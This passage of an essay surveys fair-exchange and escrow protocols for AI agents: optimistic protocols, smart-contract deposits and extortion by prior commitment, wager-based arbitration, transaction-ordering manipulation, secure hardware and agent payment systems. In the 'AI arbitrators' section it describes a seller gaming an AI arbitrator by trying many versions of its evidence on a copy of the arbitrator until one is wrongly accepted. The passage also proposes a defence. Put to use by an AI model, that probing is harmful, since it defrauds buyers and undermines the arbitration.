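Optimistic protocols keep the neutral party but rarely use it. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed one for trades such as an electronic cheque for an airline ticket. Each side first sends its signature encrypted so that only the neutral party can open it, with a proof that the right signature is inside. They then swap the signatures directly. If one side stops halfway, the other takes the encrypted copy to the neutral party, which opens it.

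Earlier versions relied on time limits. A long limit left one side waiting, and a short one put the other at risk of being cheated. In Asokan and colleagues' version, either side can end the exchange at any time by contacting the neutral party.

The order of moves still matters. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in a survey also called *Fair Exchange*, recommend that a participant go first if the neutral party can cancel what the participant sends, as with some card payments, and wait if the neutral party can supply the participant's item from a stored copy.

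Avoiding the neutral party also has a drawback. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, studies optimistic protocols that are fair and never force anyone to wait indefinitely. It proves that a party that prefers waiting to calling the neutral party must, at some point, let the other decide alone whether the deal goes through.

In their example, a broker commits to selling shares at a fixed price, and a buyer commits to paying. While the buyer waits for the final message, the broker looks for someone selling the shares for less. If she finds one, she completes the deal at a profit. Otherwise, she tells the neutral party that the buyer never replied, and cancels. An AI agent acting as the buyer could give her only a few milliseconds before calling the neutral party, but then every slow connection would lead to a call.

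### A program as the escrow holder

A smart contract can do the neutral party's job because it is always available and holds the money itself. This is consistent with Even and Yacobi, since the parties still rely on a trusted arbiter, but they trust the many computers that run the ledger instead of one bank. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) explicitly describes the blockchain as the trusted arbiter.

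This works well for swapping two digital currencies. Ann and Ben each lock up their coins so that the same secret number unlocks both amounts. Ann knows the number, and when she uses it to collect Ben's coins, it becomes public and he can collect hers. If she never uses it, both get refunds after a deadline.

A file is harder, because the seller usually sends it outside the ledger. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed the double-deposit escrow that Landis and Schwartzbach later found vulnerable to prior commitments. In the usual trade, with a file worth 40 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, a price of 70 and deposits of 10, it works as follows:

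1. The seller publishes the price and a hash of the file, and deposits 10.
2. The buyer deposits 80, which is the price plus 10.
3. The seller signs the file and sends it to the buyer in encrypted form.
4. The buyer checks it against the hash, then accepts it or complains. A complaint includes the signed file, so the contract can repeat the check.

If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the price and both get their deposits back. If the buyer complains, the one in the wrong loses its deposit. If the buyer does nothing, all the money stays locked forever. The table shows each party's gain or loss, with the seller's first.

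| | Buyer accepts | Buyer complains | Buyer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller sends the right file** | 30, 30 | 30, 20 | −50, 20 |
| **Seller sends a wrong file** | 70, −70 | −10, 0 | −10, −80 |

The buyer does best by accepting the right file and complaining about a wrong one. A seller who expects this gains 30 by being honest and loses 10 by cheating. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that any deposits above zero are enough. With no deposit, a buyer who had the right file would gain 30 whether it accepted or did nothing, so the seller would depend on the buyer's goodwill.

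Their scheme doesn't protect the buyer, though, if the seller sends random characters without a valid signature. The buyer then has nothing to show the contract. It loses 80 if it complains, but only 70 if it pretends to be satisfied, because it gets its deposit back. The seller can therefore expect to be paid without delivering the file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's analysis leaves out the buyer's option to accept falsely. Landis and Schwartzbach studied a simplified version in which the seller submits the file to the contract, which can then examine what the seller sent.

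Even a perfect check shows only that the file matches its hash, not that a market forecast is any good or that a data set came from real sensors.

### Goods that software can't inspect

A program can't check on its own whether a parcel has arrived. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a contract for physical goods that relies on the buyer to confirm delivery. For a good priced at 70, the buyer and seller each lock up twice the price, 140. When the buyer confirms delivery, the seller collects 210 and the buyer 70. A buyer who has received the good but doesn't confirm loses that 70, so it has a reason to confirm.

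But the buyer has the same reason to confirm when nothing arrives. It loses 70 by confirming falsely and 140 by refusing to confirm. A seller who ships nothing can therefore expect to gain 70, compared with 30 for shipping the good. Larger deposits don't help, because they raise the cost of refusing by the same amount whether or not the good arrived.

In other versions, both sides declare whether the good arrived. They get refunds if they agree that it didn't, and lose everything they deposited if they disagree. Goharshady shows that this rewards whoever commits to a declaration first. A seller who has shipped nothing can quickly declare the good delivered, and the buyer then loses the price if it agrees or its whole deposit if it objects. A buyer who has received the good can likewise declare first that it never arrived, which puts the seller in the same position.

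Goharshady proved that every escrow contract between two self-interested parties is open to such extortion if it concerns a physical good and runs on a blockchain that allows any kind of contract. The remedies are a third party or a buyer willing to lose money to punish a cheat. People are often willing to do this, and a seller would be wary of an agent known to refuse to give in regardless of cost.

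The escrow that withstood prior commitments comes from *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020). It reintroduces a trusted arbiter, but one that is meant to go unused. The buyer deposits 70 and, if nothing arrives, disputes the delivery by adding a wager. If the seller gives up, the buyer gets everything back. If the seller matches the wager, the arbiter decides who wins. The winner gets the 70 and its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

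Suppose the arbiter is wrong 10 percent of the time and the wager is 20. If a seller that shipped nothing fights the dispute, it wins 70 one time in ten and loses 20 the rest of the time. That is an average loss of 11, so it gives up. If an honest seller that has already shipped the good fights, it wins 70 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise. That is an average gain of 61, so it fights. A buyer that has received the good therefore has no reason to open a dispute.

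The wager has to be large enough to deter dishonest sellers without deterring honest ones. If the arbiter's error rate is γ, the wager must be between 70γ/(1 − γ) and 70(1 − γ)/γ.

| Arbiter's error rate | Wagers that work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 to 630 |
| 30% | 30 to 163 |
| 45% | 57 to 86 |
| 50% | none |

### AI arbitrators

A human judge costs too much for a dispute over 70 cents, so an AI arbitrator is an obvious candidate. Schwartzbach's formula only requires it to be right more than half the time, but it would have to be that accurate on evidence that a cheat has prepared.

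Pagnia and colleagues noticed a simpler form of this problem. If a seller knows that a program will check a text for certain keywords, the seller can string the keywords together. Similarly, a dishonest seller with a copy of an AI arbitrator could try different versions of its evidence on the copy until one is accepted. If the arbitrator errs 10 percent of the time and its errors on different versions are independent, the seller has an 88 percent chance of finding a version it wrongly accepts within 20 tries. Choosing the arbitrator at random after both sides submit their evidence would make this harder.

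The American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. The AI drafts an award, but a human arbitrator still reviews it, issues it and takes responsibility for the decision.

### Who puts the transactions in order?

A smart contract follows its rules, but someone decides which messages reach it first. On many blockchains, the operators who assemble each batch of transactions can read them beforehand and choose their order. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes how operators profit from this. For example, an operator who sees a large pending purchase of a token can buy some first, let the purchase push up the price, and sell immediately afterwards.

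An auctioneer who sees the bids early can also undermine a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the auctioneer can add a fake bid of $99, and the winner pays $39 more.

When agents bargain, the operator can decide who commits first. Suppose Ann and Ben each send a contract that demands $8 if it arrives first and accepts $2 if it arrives second. Arriving first is worth $6 more, so each would pay the operator up to $6 for priority. If they bid against each other, the operator could end up with most of the $10 they were trying to divide.

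Commit-and-reveal hides the demands from the operator, but the operator could still hold back the message revealing Ben's demand until the deadline passes and he loses his deposit. A longer deadline helps if operators take turns, because someone would have to bribe many of them in a row to block the message.

### Secure hardware

A secure processor runs a program that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change, and it signs a statement identifying the program. Agents could use such a processor to disclose secrets conditionally. The two countries on the verge of war could load their agents into one processor, where B's agent would show A's agent everything, including the weak point in B's defences. The processor would then release only the agreed offer and erase the rest. It could not verify the facts that B supplied.

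The processor also has to restrict what the agents can send out. Pagnia and colleagues considered letting each party supply a program to check the other's item, but saw that a cheater could write a program that secretly sends them the item and then rejects it.

If Ann and Ben each own a secure processor, either can still cut the cable before the last message. But *Policies for Fair Exchanges of Resources* (2024) describes Even and Yacobi's result as ruling out only deterministic protocols, which make no random choices. The processors could exchange 100 encrypted messages and secretly pick one at random to complete the swap. Someone who cut the cable would then have only about a 1 percent chance of picking the right moment.

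All this requires trust in the manufacturer and in whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel's secure processors use to prove what software they are running.

Cryptography can also prove, without special hardware, which program a machine ran, but the proofs take a lot of computation. In 2023 Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs worked for language models the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, but made the models run 10 to 20 times slower.

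### What is running, and what is still a proposal

The best-known payment systems for AI agents don't provide fair exchange. One of them, x402, which the American company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets a website answer an agent's request with a price. The agent pays in digital dollars and receives the page or data. The basic version has no escrow, so a seller can take the money and send something worthless. Many of these payments are for a few cents, so the buyer risks little each time, as in an exchange split into small batches.

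Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, deals with a different problem, which is how a shop can check that an agent had authority to buy. It records the user's signed permission for the purchase. This record can serve as evidence in a dispute, but someone else has to decide the outcome.

More complete schemes for fair exchange are mostly still proposals, many of them for selling data. In *PriME-Deal* (2026), the seller pays an extra deposit, and the contract freezes the buyer's payment until the seller reveals part of the decryption key. *PriME-Deal* describes its contract as a mediator that requires no trust, but the design also includes a credential-issuing authority that everyone has to trust completely. *DEXO* (2025) objects that several earlier contract-based schemes don't check the quality of a data source.

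At least one working system offers escrow for agents. Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for AI agents, runs a marketplace in which a smart contract holds the buyer's payment while the seller's agent does the work. The contract releases the money once the buyer or a separate evaluator agent approves the result. If the buyer decides, the seller again depends on the buyer's honesty. Using an evaluator means relying on a neutral party again, this time an AI agent, and there is little public evidence of how often such evaluators are wrong.
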